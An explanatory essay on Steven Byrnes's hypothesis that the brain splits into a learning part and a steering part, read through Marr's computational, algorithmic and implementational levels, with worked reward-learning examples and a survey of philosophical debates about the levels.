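# Marr's levels of analysis and the division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part

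## What is the claimed split between a learning part and a steering part?

The learning-and-steering picture is a hypothesis about how the brains of humans and other vertebrates divide their work. According to the hypothesis, most of the brain starts life with nothing useful stored in it and becomes useful by learning from experience. The much smaller remainder, laid out mostly by the genes, runs the animal's instincts and sends the learning part rewards and other signals that shape what it learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, developed the hypothesis in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. He calls them the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem, or the learning part and the steering part.

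### Which structures belong to which part

In the revised series, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume to the learning part. Most of that is cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Byrnes counts the whole cortex, including the neocortex, which in adults handles seeing, hearing, language and planning, the hippocampus, which stores memories of events and places, and part of the amygdala, a cluster of cells involved in fear and other emotions. The learning part also includes the striatum, a group of structures under the cortex that help an animal choose between actions and learn from reward, and the cerebellum, the tightly folded structure at the back of the head best known for smoothing movement. The cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%, so the total only just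 reaches 90%, and "more than 90%" is a loose figure.

The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing and many reflexes, and has its own circuits for sight and movement. Byrnes adds a few smaller structures, including parts of the pallidum, which lies next to the striatum. He doesn't classify the thalamus, through which most sensory signals reach the cortex, as purely a learning structure, though he thinks one of its main functions is to take part in the cortex's learning. He has revised this division before, and he expects minor exceptions to it, such as a small nucleus inside a learning structure that turns out to control an instinct.

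The 90% refers to the proportion of brain tissue in the learning part, not the proportion of behaviour that an animal learns. If the hypothesis is right, anything useful an animal does before it has learned anything comes from the other 10%.

### What "learning from scratch" means

A system learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its outputs initially help the organism no more often than chance would, and become helpful only through learning within that organism's lifetime. One of his examples is an artificial neural network, which computes with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers usually set the weights at random before training, so the network's first answers about a photograph are noise. Training then adjusts the weights, example by example, until the answers are good. His other example is a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until somebody writes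 to it. The drive does not get better at anything, but it shows how something can be worth having even though it is useless at first. Byrnes invites neuroscientists to think of the hippocampus in this way, and then to think of the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum as more elaborate kinds of memory.

Some learning may happen in the womb, where a fetus already receives sounds, signals from its own body and the results of its own movements. Byrnes therefore admits that "useless at birth" is an oversimplification. Prenatal learning would also make the hypothesis harder to test on newborns.

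On Byrnes's account the cortex is still not a blank slate, because the genome supplies the rules for changing connections and for turning current inputs into outputs, as well as the large-scale wiring between regions. It also sets how fast each region learns and at what age it learns best, among other things, and chemical signals such as acetylcholine can change some of these settings from moment to moment. The definition doesn't limit how complex any of this can be. Byrnes writes that a cortex with fifty thousand different learning rules in fifty thousand patches would still satisfy it, although he doubts that the cortex is like that. The definition excludes only innate content, meaning connection strengths that make the cortex do something useful before it has learned.

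A reader objected in the comments that learning everything from scratch seems infeasible in practice. The reader's example was image recognition, where networks did poorly until engineers built in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Byrnes replied that the example fits his claim, because a network with that assumption built in still begins with random weights. I think this answers the objection, but it also makes his claim weaker, since learning from scratch can then include built-in assumptions.

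The hypothesis is harder to refute when the definition allows more innate structure. Evidence of inborn order in the cortex counts against it only if that order does something useful before learning.

Learning from scratch does not necessarily mean learning from the environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but does not know how to produce one. Another part of the brain learns how by trial and error, with the brainstem scoring its attempts. Every bird of the species ends up singing, and a biologist would rightly call the song innate, although each bird had to learn the skill. Real songbirds are more complicated. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher who has taken up Byrnes's ideas, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a young bird memorises an older bird's song, and that dopamine-releasing cells then respond according to whether a practice note came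 closer to or moved further from the memorised version. These birds therefore learn part of the standard for a good song as well as the skill of singing it.

The definition is also narrower than "plasticity", neuroscientists' term for any lasting change in the brain. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes an animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. Byrnes does not count this as the kind of learning the cortex does, because the circuit works like a tally with perhaps a single adjustable number. He grants that there is a grey area between the two in principle, but says he has met few doubtful cases in practice.

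### What the steering part does

The steering part does some of its work without the learning part. It releases digestive enzymes during a meal, and it runs the reactions that an animal needs from birth or that would be dangerous to get wrong even once. The rest of its work is to train the learning part.

Reward is the best-known training signal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that get a high score. The reward is the score, and the reward function is the rule that computes it. Byrnes places the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where it makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. Other training signals work as corrections. For example, a circuit in the learning part might predict a sweet taste, then adjust based on whether a signal arrives from the brainstem's taste circuits a moment later.

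Similar learners can therefore grow into very different animals. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts and a human gets one for other people's approval. Marblestone adds in Asterisk that a reward for survival or offspring would be useless as a training signal because it would come far too late to shape a young animal's behaviour. Evolution therefore had to rely on rewards for more immediate things, such as warmth, food, play and exploration. Byrnes traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to this innate reward function. He argues partly by analogy with AI. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) he observes that if the reward in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, were always zero, the program would make random moves forever and never come to pursue a cause. This shows that a learner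 like MuZero needs a reward from somewhere, but not that the hypothalamus and brainstem are the only source in a brain.

A person who blunders in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, even though the steering part has no concept of a colleague. To explain this, Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors and locates mainly in the striatum. Each one receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict one particular signal of the steering part, such as the one that goes with crying or with running away. Once trained, it converts any thought, however novel, into a prediction of that signal, and genetically specified circuits can respond to the prediction. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

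### The mouse and the dark shape overhead

Byrnes's favourite example of an innate reaction is a mouse running from a dark shape that grows larger in the upper part of its view. Such a shape is often a diving bird. According to Byrnes, the mouse's brainstem has a detector for this pattern that connects directly to a brainstem circuit for running away.

A mouse also has a visual cortex, which analyses the same scene in more detail, but Byrnes argues that the escape circuit cannot get its signal from there. To build in a reaction, the genes must connect particular detecting cells to particular cells that start the escape. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, experience determines which of its cells, if any, come to respond to growing dark shapes, and these may differ from mouse to mouse. The escape circuit therefore needs a detector whose cells respond to the same thing in every mouse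 before any learning. The superior colliculus, a visual centre at the top of the brainstem, can supply one.

By the same reasoning, other senses should also have two pathways, and Byrnes points out that taste has both a cortical area and a brainstem nucleus. He considers this doubling good engineering, because a brain that contains a learner also needs some sensors whose meaning is fixed in advance. The neuroscientist David Linden, by contrast, has cited such doubling as a sign of evolution's clumsy design. Sensors with fixed meanings can also provide training signals. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that the superior colliculus picks out faces before the learning part has learned what a face looks like.

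The mouse example assumes that the cortex starts out empty, so it cannot also be evidence for that claim. If the cortex contained innate detectors, the genes could connect those to the escape circuit. Experiments do fit Byrnes's account of the reaction itself. *Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) confirmed earlier results that the visual cortex has little influence on the instinctive escape. But someone who believes in innate cortical circuits could easily accept that mice don't need the cortex for this reaction.

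### Who else holds a similar view

Byrnes credits Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain theory, as an influence. Hawkins divides the brain into an "old" part and a "new" part in much the same places as Byrnes does, but they disagree about where motives come from. As Byrnes reads him, Hawkins attributes lofty aims such as understanding the universe to the new part, and hunger and sex to the old one. Byrnes traces all of these motives to the steering part.

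Marblestone differs from Byrnes mostly in emphasis. In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals for different areas of the cortex, and he still regards those signals as the main thing AI researchers could learn from neuroscience. According to the notes to his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the brain's "secret sauce" is its reward functions, not its architecture. Byrnes spends more of his effort arguing that the cortex starts out empty.

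Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes guesses that he would accept most of the rest. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) sets out to explain the learning procedure itself, and requires any such explanation to succeed at all three of Marr's levels: computational, algorithmic and implementational. Byrnes deliberately leaves the procedure aside because he thinks its details would help people build powerful AI much more than they would help anyone make it safe. He would like researchers to stop looking for those details until safety work has caught up.

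The closest match Byrnes has found to this split is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017) by George Ellis and Mark Solms, which divides the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains in nearly the same way. Their terms suggest a slightly different test, based on how easily the wiring changes. Byrnes asks whether a structure is useful before it learns. A circuit that is both changeable and useful from the start could be classified differently under the two tests.

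Many people disagree with the proponents of this split. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the mind contains specialised innate modules, so Byrnes expects them to reject the idea that the cortex starts out empty. He expects the same of anyone who likens evolution to pretraining a neural network, since a pretrained network is already useful when further training begins. He also counts as opponents people who never consider the split. Anthony Zador, for instance, discusses innateness for the brain as a whole in his 2019 critique of pure learning, without considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ. Byrnes says he is unsure how mainstream his view is, and that most neuroscientists have probably never thought about the question in his terms.

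### Why AGI researchers care

The hypothesis matters outside neuroscience because of its implications for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve problems and carry out tasks as broadly as people can. Engineers who built AGI on the brain's principles would have to write its reward function themselves, and they could write any they liked. Byrnes expects that the wrong choice would produce a system indifferent to human welfare, and he says nobody yet knows the right one. Learning from scratch makes the choice harder, because a programmer who wants the system to cure Alzheimer's disease cannot simply point to that concept in the code. The concept, if the system has it at all, lies somewhere in a mass of learned, unlabelled data. All this depends on AGI turning out to be brain-like. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if large language models reach AGI by another route,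 Byrnes's model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety.

People who object to the hypothesis mostly cite facts about brains, and it is often unclear what those facts would refute. Byrnes's central claim, that "certain types of algorithms are only in certain parts of the brain", is about both procedures and places, and his talk of steering adds a claim about what each part is for. Discovering that one nucleus belongs to the other part might not affect the case about AGI, while a discovery about how rewards arise might overturn it without changing which regions belong to which part. So before weighing the objections, one has to settle whether the split is a claim about the problem the brain solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, or the tissue that carries out the procedure.

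## What do Marr's three levels separate, and what do they leave out?

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, introduced the distinction between a problem, the procedure that solves it and the tissue that carries out the procedure. Many researchers of his time recorded from single nerve cells and noted what made each one fire. Marr doubted that any number of such findings would explain how animals see. In *Vision* (1982) he compared the method to studying bird flight by examining only feathers, which make sense only to someone who also knows some aerodynamics. He proposed asking three kinds of question about any system that processes information, and he introduced them with the example of a supermarket cash register.

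### The cash register

The computational level covers what a machine does and why that is the right thing to do, regardless of how the machine works inside. Marr explained why a cash register adds by listing rules a bill should follow: a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for the goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them all at once, and returning an item should cancel its price. He took these rules to define addition, whereas multiplying the prices would make the whole basket free if one item were free.

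The algorithmic level covers how the register gets from the prices to the total. The register needs a way of representing numbers and a procedure for combining them, and the representation affects which procedures are practical. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Adding column by column and carrying works in Arabic numerals and in binary, but Roman numerals have no such columns. Even within one notation, a register could add 5 to 37 by carrying or by counting up from 37 one step at a time. Both procedures give 42, but counting becomes impractically slow when the number being added is large.

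The implementational level covers how a physical system holds the representation and carries out the procedure. A mechanical register can store each digit as the position of a wheel with ten notches, and an electronic one can store it as voltages in a circuit. A child with a pencil may follow the same column-by-column procedure as either machine. Marr also describes a computer that Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. It played noughts and crosses by a standard procedure that cannot lose and that people had also programmed into ordinary computers.

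Many algorithms can therefore compute the same function, and one algorithm can run on many machines. Marr described the three levels as loosely coupled. The hardware still makes some procedures more attractive than others. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, so it can practically use procedures that do many things at once, where a conventional computer would go step by step.

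Readers of Marr often drop the "why" from the computational level and keep only a description of inputs and outputs. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) illustrates the "why" with a brain circuit that controls eye movements. The circuit receives signals for how fast the eye should move and sends out signals for where it should point. It does this by integration, which means keeping a running total of velocity over time. It integrates rather than, say, multiplies because an eye's position is the running total of its velocity. A researcher who looked only at the circuit would miss this explanation, because it depends on a fact about the eye.

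### Learning from reward, with numbers

Reinforcement learning fits Marr's three levels unusually well. Niv and Langdon (2016), in *Reinforcement learning with Marr*, write that many people see it as the "poster child" for the levels, but they find open questions at every one.

Suppose that a light comes on and a drop of juice always follows. At the computational level, the animal's problem is to predict how much reward the light promises, because an animal that knows what is coming can prepare for it and can choose between options. At the algorithmic level, one simple procedure keeps a number for the light, its value, and corrects that number after each trial:

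error = reward − value

new value = old value + ½ × error

The value starts at 0 and the juice counts as a reward of 1. Learning half of each error gives these results:

| Trial | Value before | Reward | Error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error halves on each trial, so the value approaches 1 and learning slows as the juice becomes less surprising. If the juice does not arrive on the fourth trial, the error is −0.875 and the value drops to 0.4375.

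An animal could attack the same problem differently, by remembering every past reward and taking the average. It would then predict 1 after a single rewarded trial, and after three rewards and one disappointment it would predict 0.75, not 0.4375. The two procedures have the same goal but make different predictions along the way, so an experimenter can tell them apart by watching how fast an animal learns and how fast it gives up. Two ways of adding are harder to tell apart because they always give the same total, so the goal "add the prices" determines the output more fully than "predict the reward" does.

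The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a version of the correction rule in 1972, in which an animal learns only when an outcome violates its prediction. As Starkweather and Uchida recount, computer scientists later arrived at temporal-difference learning, which also learns from errors but compares predictions from one moment to the next within a trial. In its simplest form, the error is the reward received now, plus the value of the next moment, minus the value of the present one. Once the animal has fully learned that the light means juice, the positive error comes at the light instead of the juice. When the light comes on unannounced, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 1. When the juice arrives, the reward is 1, but the animal had predicted 1 and expects nothing further, so the error is 0. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1.

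All these formulas take the reward as given. The arithmetic doesn't explain why juice should count as 1 in the table and an electric shock should not. If every shock were entered as a 1, the rule would learn to value whatever came before a shock, in the same way and just as fast. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the levels to DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Its goal is to choose actions that maximise reward, its algorithm is a form of temporal-difference learning, and its implementation consists of a neural network and the surrounding software. DQN's reward is also an input, which its designers took from the game's score. An animal has no designer to supply the reward, and Byrnes assigns that role to the steering part.

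The proposed physical carrier of the error is a group of nerve cells in the midbrain, the upper end of the brainstem, that release the chemical dopamine. In recordings from the 1990s, their firing closely matched the temporal-difference error. The cells fired in a burst at an unexpected reward, fired at the cue instead once the animal had learned, and went quiet when an expected reward did not arrive.

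The match has not settled what the cells compute. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman (2018), in *Rethinking dopamine as generalized prediction error*, regard the reward-error theory as highly successful, but cite several lines of evidence that the cells also signal errors about sensory events unrelated to reward. They propose that dopamine signals both kinds of error. Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based predictions for dopamine*, likewise conclude that the signal reflects more about an expected outcome than a single number for how good it is. Other researchers think that ordinary reward errors, together with a general signal of surprise, could explain dopamine's part in more sophisticated kinds of learning. The simple rule in the table is a good first approximation of what dopamine neurons do, but it may be incomplete.

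### Levels of analysis are not sizes

Neuroscientists also use the word "level" for parts and wholes. A brain consists of regions, regions of circuits, circuits of cells and cells of molecules. Bechtel and Shagrir call these levels of organisation and insist that they differ from Marr's levels of analysis, which are different questions about the same system.

Marr's levels are not levels of size, so the computational level need not concern the whole animal, the algorithmic level its circuits or the implementational level its cells. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a design in which two elements suppress each other. Such a pair can work as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input has fallen much lower. Biologists have found this design in networks of genes inside single cells, and it works the same way whatever the two elements are made of. An account of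 organisation, the kind of account that belongs at Marr's algorithmic level, can therefore apply to molecules. Conversely, the claim that the cerebellum stores motor skills is about physical realisation, although the cerebellum contains billions of cells.

Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, suggests that researchers will often benefit from asking all three of Marr's questions at each level of organisation. For example, they can ask what a single cell computes and why, by what steps, and in which of its parts. Levels of organisation may be less orderly than the word "level" implies. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a paper on memory traces, treats circuits and networks as overlapping structures that span different sizes instead of nesting inside one another.

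### What a location claim leaves open

A location claim identifies which brain structure carries out a given function or algorithm. For example, in cats, monkeys and goldfish, the cells that integrate horizontal eye velocity appear to lie in two small clusters in the brainstem. This locates the integration but doesn't explain how the cells keep the running total. Cells in a loop could do it by repeatedly exciting one another, or single cells could do it by continuing to fire after their input stops.

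Location is therefore only one part of the implementational level. A full account would also cover the types of cell, their connections, the signals they exchange and the physical changes by which they learn. Zednik defines the whole level by the question "where?", but he means this broadly, and naming a region is only the coarsest answer. A complete answer identifies all the parts in which a mechanism's operations take place, from molecules upwards, and how those parts fit together.

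The dispute about dopamine shows that a good claim about location may settle little. Gardner and colleagues and the defenders of the pure reward-error theory are discussing the same cells in the same place, but they disagree about which errors those cells signal.

A location claim can also be too vague to be useful if nobody has said precisely what the structure is supposed to do. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, compares such claims to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from bumps on the skull. In an experiment by his group, volunteers learned to sort items into two categories by a rule that had exceptions. A standard comparison of brain scans found no region that responded significantly more to the exceptions than to ordinary items. The researchers then used a computer model of the learning process to calculate, for each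 trial, how strongly the model recognised the item and how much it had to correct itself. Activity in the medial temporal lobes, the region that includes the hippocampus, rose and fell with both quantities. This activity was already in the scans, but the researchers could find it only once they had a procedure to look for.

### How many levels, and of which system?

The philosopher Ron McClamrock thinks Marr's scheme contains a good idea and a confusion. In *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), he argues that each step down a level combines two changes that can happen separately. One breaks an operation into smaller operations. The other switches from describing a thing by its role in its surroundings to describing it by its own form, as when we go from talking about the number 37 to talking about the marks "3" and "7". An operation can also be broken down any number of times. A program in a high-level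 language runs on simpler instructions, which run on simpler ones still, and each layer has its own algorithm. The number of such layers in a brain has to be discovered, and McClamrock sees no reason why it should be one.

McClamrock would therefore keep the three questions but drop the idea of three fixed levels. Researchers can pick any layer of a system and ask about its structure, what it contributes to the larger system, and how its basic parts work. He discusses a 1985 dispute between the psychologist Donald Broadbent and James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who modelled memory with networks of simple units. Broadbent thought the networks merely implemented the algorithms of traditional psychology, while McClelland and Rumelhart said their models belonged at the algorithmic level. McClamrock thinks the dispute was unnecessary, since both kinds of model could describe real algorithms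 at different layers.

Gualtiero Piccinini, another philosopher, is harsher, calling Marr's distinction "a mess" in the blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*. He too complains that brains have many layers of mechanism. He adds that the name "computational level" is misleading, because saying what an organ is for, as one can for a stomach or a liver, does not show that it computes anything. He also denies that there is a clean line between algorithm and implementation. Few procedures run on every machine, so working out which procedure a system follows requires learning a good deal about how it is built.

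One reader, Basileios Kroustallis, replied under the post that Marr went beyond stating what vision is for and tried to prove that certain facts about the physical world, such as the continuity of surfaces, determine which computation is the right one. Piccinini has also argued, with Carl Craver, that Marr's computational and algorithmic levels are both sketches of a mechanism, with details still to fill in. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, reject this. They say that if any two levels belong together, it is the algorithmic and the implementational, because both concern the inside of the system, while the computational level also concerns the world around it.

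McClamrock's point applies to claims about learning and steering. Such a claim can change level when someone redraws the system, so calling it algorithmic is incomplete without naming the system. If the system is whatever predicts juice, the half-the-error rule is its algorithm. If the system is the whole animal, whose problem is to survive and reproduce, then having a reward learner at all is part of the solution, and the half-the-error rule is a lower-level detail. Hamrick and Mohamed deliberately redraw the system in their discussion of the Atari program. The network that processes the screen is part of the program's implementation, but taken alone it has its own goal (a compact description of the picture), algorithm and hardware.

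Piccinini's objection to the word "computational" matters much less for this purpose, because the truth of a statement about what the steering part is for does not depend on whether we call regulating hunger a computation.

### Where research should start

Jonathan Pillow, a neuroscientist at Princeton, once revered the three levels but now argues against them. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024), he argues that Marr favoured the computational level. Marr wrote that it is easier to understand an algorithm by studying the problem it solves than the hardware, and Pillow thinks this advice has mostly failed.

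Starting from a theory of the problem worked for simple problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain could locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear, using nerve fibres that delay the signal by different amounts. Decades later, researchers found evidence for such fibres in the owl's brainstem. For harder problems such as recognising objects, Pillow says, even stating the problem usefully is difficult. Marr's own proposals for vision were dead ends, and the programs that overtook them learned from huge collections of pictures. Neuroscientists who simply recorded from brains found things that no theory of the problem had predicted, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

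Máté Lengyel, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, defended the levels against Pillow in a 2019 debate at a symposium in Marr's memory. In his companion article, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* (2024), he argues that they are still valuable nearly forty years after *Vision*. *Three Levels of Analyses*, a University of Basel teaching page, describes his approach as pluralistic, extending Marr's insight to present-day computational neuroscience. A pluralist could accept most of Pillow's examples, which are evidence against always starting from the problem but not against asking about it at all. Pillow himself grants that the levels have some value, but wants neuroscientists to stop treating them as the default.

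Love shares some of Pillow's distrust of the computational level, for a different reason. Researchers who work there often assume that people solve a problem in the best possible way. When behaviour doesn't fit, they can revise their assumptions about the problem until it does, so a failed prediction need not count against the theory. Love would start from the algorithmic level, which he calls a bridge, because researchers can test an algorithm's predictions about choices and reaction times and also compare its internal steps with brain activity. In one study, Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Love tested whether people learn categories by storing individual examples or an average. Both theories fitted people's choices very well, but the theory of stored examples fitted brain activity better. Favouring that theory for this reason means assuming that the better theory is the one whose internal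 changes match changes in the brain, which Love thinks should not be controversial.

Pillow's charge of favouritism is about which level scientists should study first. It does not undermine the questions themselves, so we can still sort objections to Byrnes's split by level without believing that any level should come first. Love's complaint has more force here, because a claim that the brain has to solve a certain problem is easy to protect from evidence. Such a claim should count for little until it leads to a claim about procedures that an experiment could contradict.

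Pillow also doubts that the levels separate in brains as they do in digital computers. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who pointed out that Marr must be wrong if, as some modellers of neural networks believe, the connection is the computation. Love's results also blur the line between implementation and algorithm, since he used brain scans to choose between algorithms. So it would be a mistake to dismiss a finding as irrelevant to the algorithm because it belongs to the implementational level. The three levels leave open how much we can learn about an algorithm by studying brain tissue.

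### Learning has no level of its own

Pillow's last complaint is that the list of levels is arbitrary. Marr and Tomaso Poggio began with four in 1976, and in 2012 Poggio proposed seven, adding learning and evolution among others. Poggio wanted to place learning above the computational level and was sure that Marr would have agreed. Pillow adds that nobody can say where artificial neural networks with feedback connections belong. One can argue for any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the problem.

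The omission of learning matters a great deal for a theory about learning from scratch. A cash register leaves the factory able to add and never gets better at it, so Marr's example gives no reason to ask where the procedure came from. A description of a learner has to cover both the learning rule, such as correcting half of each error, and the skill that the learner has after many corrections, such as recognising a face or planning a route. Each has its own problem, steps and physical basis. Byrnes's claim that the cortex starts out empty is about the skill, not the rule. Finding a clever algorithm in an adult cortex does not refute that claim, because the cortex may have learned the algorithm.

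## Is the split a claim about function, algorithm or location?

Byrnes's hypothesis combines several claims, and people who restate it usually keep them together. In a few sentences in Asterisk, for example, Marblestone lists the structures in the learning part, explains what they do and adds that they produce little of use at birth. If we sort the claims by Marr's levels, evidence that seems to count against the whole hypothesis may count against only one of them.

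### The claims one by one

| Claim | Level | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An animal needs skills that its genes cannot supply in advance, and a standard of what is good and bad for it. | Computational | Animals that cope with new situations by inborn behaviour alone, or that learn useful skills with no standard to guide them |
| The skills come from a learner whose starting state contains nothing useful. The standard comes from rules that the genes fix. | Algorithmic | A learner that is useful before it has learned, or a standard that animals mostly learn |
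| The learner is in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The rules are in the hypothalamus and brainstem. | Location, which is part of the implementational level | A useful inborn circuit in the cortex, or a large learner in the brainstem |

A claim at the computational level needs a reason why the brain would be split this way, and the reason is that animals face both lasting dangers and new situations. Falling from a height has been bad for mammals for thousands of generations, so evolution could build in a reaction to it. But no ancestor ever met a rocket engine, and people can still learn what its parts are for. Animals need to learn because genes that listed every response would leave them helpless when they met anything new, and they need a standard because without one they would have no reason to learn one thing rather than another.

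This much is hard to dispute. Even someone who thinks evolution pretrains the cortex, a view Byrnes rejects, can accept it. It doesn't require two systems, since a single network could contain both the skills and the standard.

Serious disagreement begins with the algorithmic claim that the skills and the standard come from different kinds of procedure. A learner has many adjustable quantities and a general rule for adjusting them, while fixed rules deal with particular cases, such as a dark shape overhead. Byrnes suggests a rough test for telling them apart, which is to ask whether a bigger version of the system would work better after training. Enlarging a neural network usually helps, but enlarging the mouse circuit that keeps a tally of fights makes no sense, because a tally needs only one number. Because the test is about procedures, it applies to a computer program as easily as to a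 piece of brain.

The algorithmic claim could be true even if the location claim were false. A learning program and the rule that computes its reward remain different programs even when they run on the same chip. Similarly, a brain could have patches of learning cells next to hard-wired cells in every region.

If researchers discovered a small inborn circuit in the human cortex that makes newborns turn towards faces, the location claim would have an exception. The algorithmic claim would still hold if nearly all other skills came from a learner that started out useless, and the computational claim would not be affected.

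### Where "from scratch" belongs

The phrase "learning from scratch" is harder to place than the rest of the hypothesis. Imagine two rats that follow the correction rule described earlier, which moves the value of a light halfway towards the reward on each trial. The blank rat starts at 0 and reaches 0.875 after juice follows the light three times. The pre-wired rat has never seen the light but was born with a value of 0.875. If the light then comes on without juice, both values fall to 0.4375. The values will stay equal on later trials as long as the rats have the same experiences.

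From that point the two rats compute the same function by the same procedure, but only the blank rat learned from scratch. So the phrase "learned from scratch" must describe where an adult's ability came from, not what the adult computes or how.

One way to deal with this is to define the system to cover the learner's whole life, not just adulthood. The input is then everything the rat has experienced so far, and the output is its present prediction. The procedure consists of a starting value and a rule for changing it. On this analysis, "from scratch" is a claim about the starting value, so it belongs at the algorithmic level.

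Byrnes's definition, however, is worded in terms of whether the system's first outputs help the organism, rather than in terms of starting values. Whether they help depends on the world as well as on the system. The pre-wired rat's value is useful where lights signal juice and harmful where they signal shocks. On Bechtel and Shagrir's reading of Marr, this relation between a system and its surroundings belongs to the computational level. So Byrnes describes the immature cortex partly in computational terms, as useless to the animal, and explains the uselessness in algorithmic terms, by random starting weights "or something equivalent".

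The other way is to treat learning itself as the problem the animal has to solve, which is to work out what to expect next given everything that has happened so far. Some psychologists approach such problems with Bayesian models, which calculate how far each observation should change the learner's existing belief. Bechtel and Shagrir note that proponents of these models present them as theories at the computational level. A Bayesian learner has to begin with some belief, called a prior, so "from scratch" becomes a claim about the learner's prior assumptions.

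On this analysis the two rats compute different functions, because they would draw different conclusions from the same experience. After the three rewarded trials that bring the blank rat to 0.875, the pre-wired rat would reach about 0.984. The gap between them halves on every trial and is below 0.001 after ten, so the head start makes a large difference only while the animal has little experience.

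On the same analysis, a system can learn from scratch and still begin with a powerful assumption about how the world is organised. Suppose two learners have no idea whether red lights mean juice. The cautious learner treats every light as a separate case, while the bold learner assumes that all red lights mean the same thing, though it doesn't know what. Neither does better than chance at the start, so both learn from scratch. After a single red light followed by juice, the bold learner expects juice from every red light, while the cautious one has learned only about that light.

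The reader who brought up image recognition in the comments on *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* also asked what Byrnes gains by keeping inborn information out of the starting strengths of the connections, since it can still be in the learning rule or the large-scale wiring. For example, a cortex could start out blank and have a learning rule that sets every connection to its adult value at the first step.

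Byrnes's definition has to exclude such a rule, because otherwise it would allow any inborn skill. It can do so if "learning" means that the result depends on experience. An animal with the trick rule would develop the same skill whatever happened to it, so the skill would be a product of growth rather than learning.

It matters to Byrnes whether an animal's assumptions are in the large-scale wiring or in the connection strengths, because this affects which cells the genes can target, as with the mouse's escape circuit. It would make no difference if only the content of the assumptions mattered. He writes that natural selection would favor making people feel good about the idea of having many descendants, but a cortex that learns from scratch has no fixed cells for that idea, and some people never form it. An inborn descendants detector in a fixed place would solve this problem.

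Two learners could make the same predictions after every possible history and still differ in whether the genes contain information about where to find a given concept. The difficulty of finding a learned concept isn't specific to nerve cells, because a programmer who wants a system to cure Alzheimer's disease faces it too. It concerns how a system represents what it knows, which Marr treated as a question for the algorithmic level. The analysis in terms of prior assumptions is legitimate, but it leaves out the feature that makes learning from scratch a problem for AI safety. For Byrnes's purposes, then, "from scratch" is best understood as an algorithmic claim about the learner.

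### What Byrnes's own words support

Byrnes's most anatomical claim is that certain types of algorithms are "only in certain parts of the brain". It directly follows his disclaimer that the hypothesis makes no blanket claims about which functions the brain has or lacks. He assigns kinds of algorithm, rather than functions, to places, since the cortex and the brainstem both handle vision and movement. He must therefore be able to say what a from-scratch learner is without mentioning the cortex, or the claim would be true by definition.

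The word "only" still makes this a strong claim about places, and Byrnes relies on it. He reasons that if the cortex, striatum or cerebellum does something useful, it must have learned to do so, and he then asks what it learned from and where the correct answers came from. He also infers that if a newborn does something useful without having learned it, the hypothalamus and brainstem must be mainly responsible. Neither inference follows from the weaker claim that the brain contains a learner somewhere and fixed rules somewhere else.

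Byrnes says that his confidence comes above all from having worked under this constraint for years. He expected that a false assumption would soon lead him to a dead end, but he kept finding satisfying explanations of facts about the brain and the mind. This is good evidence that he believes the claim but weak evidence that it is true, because he is reporting his own success.

Some of his other remarks favour the functional reading. He points out that the same chemical change at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, could serve a from-scratch learner in one part of the brain and a simple tally in another, so a biochemist who studied only the synapse could not tell which it was. He also mentions that the olfactory bulb, which handles smell, develops as part of the cortex in the embryo but reportedly works as part of the thalamus, and he accepts that it may be an exception.

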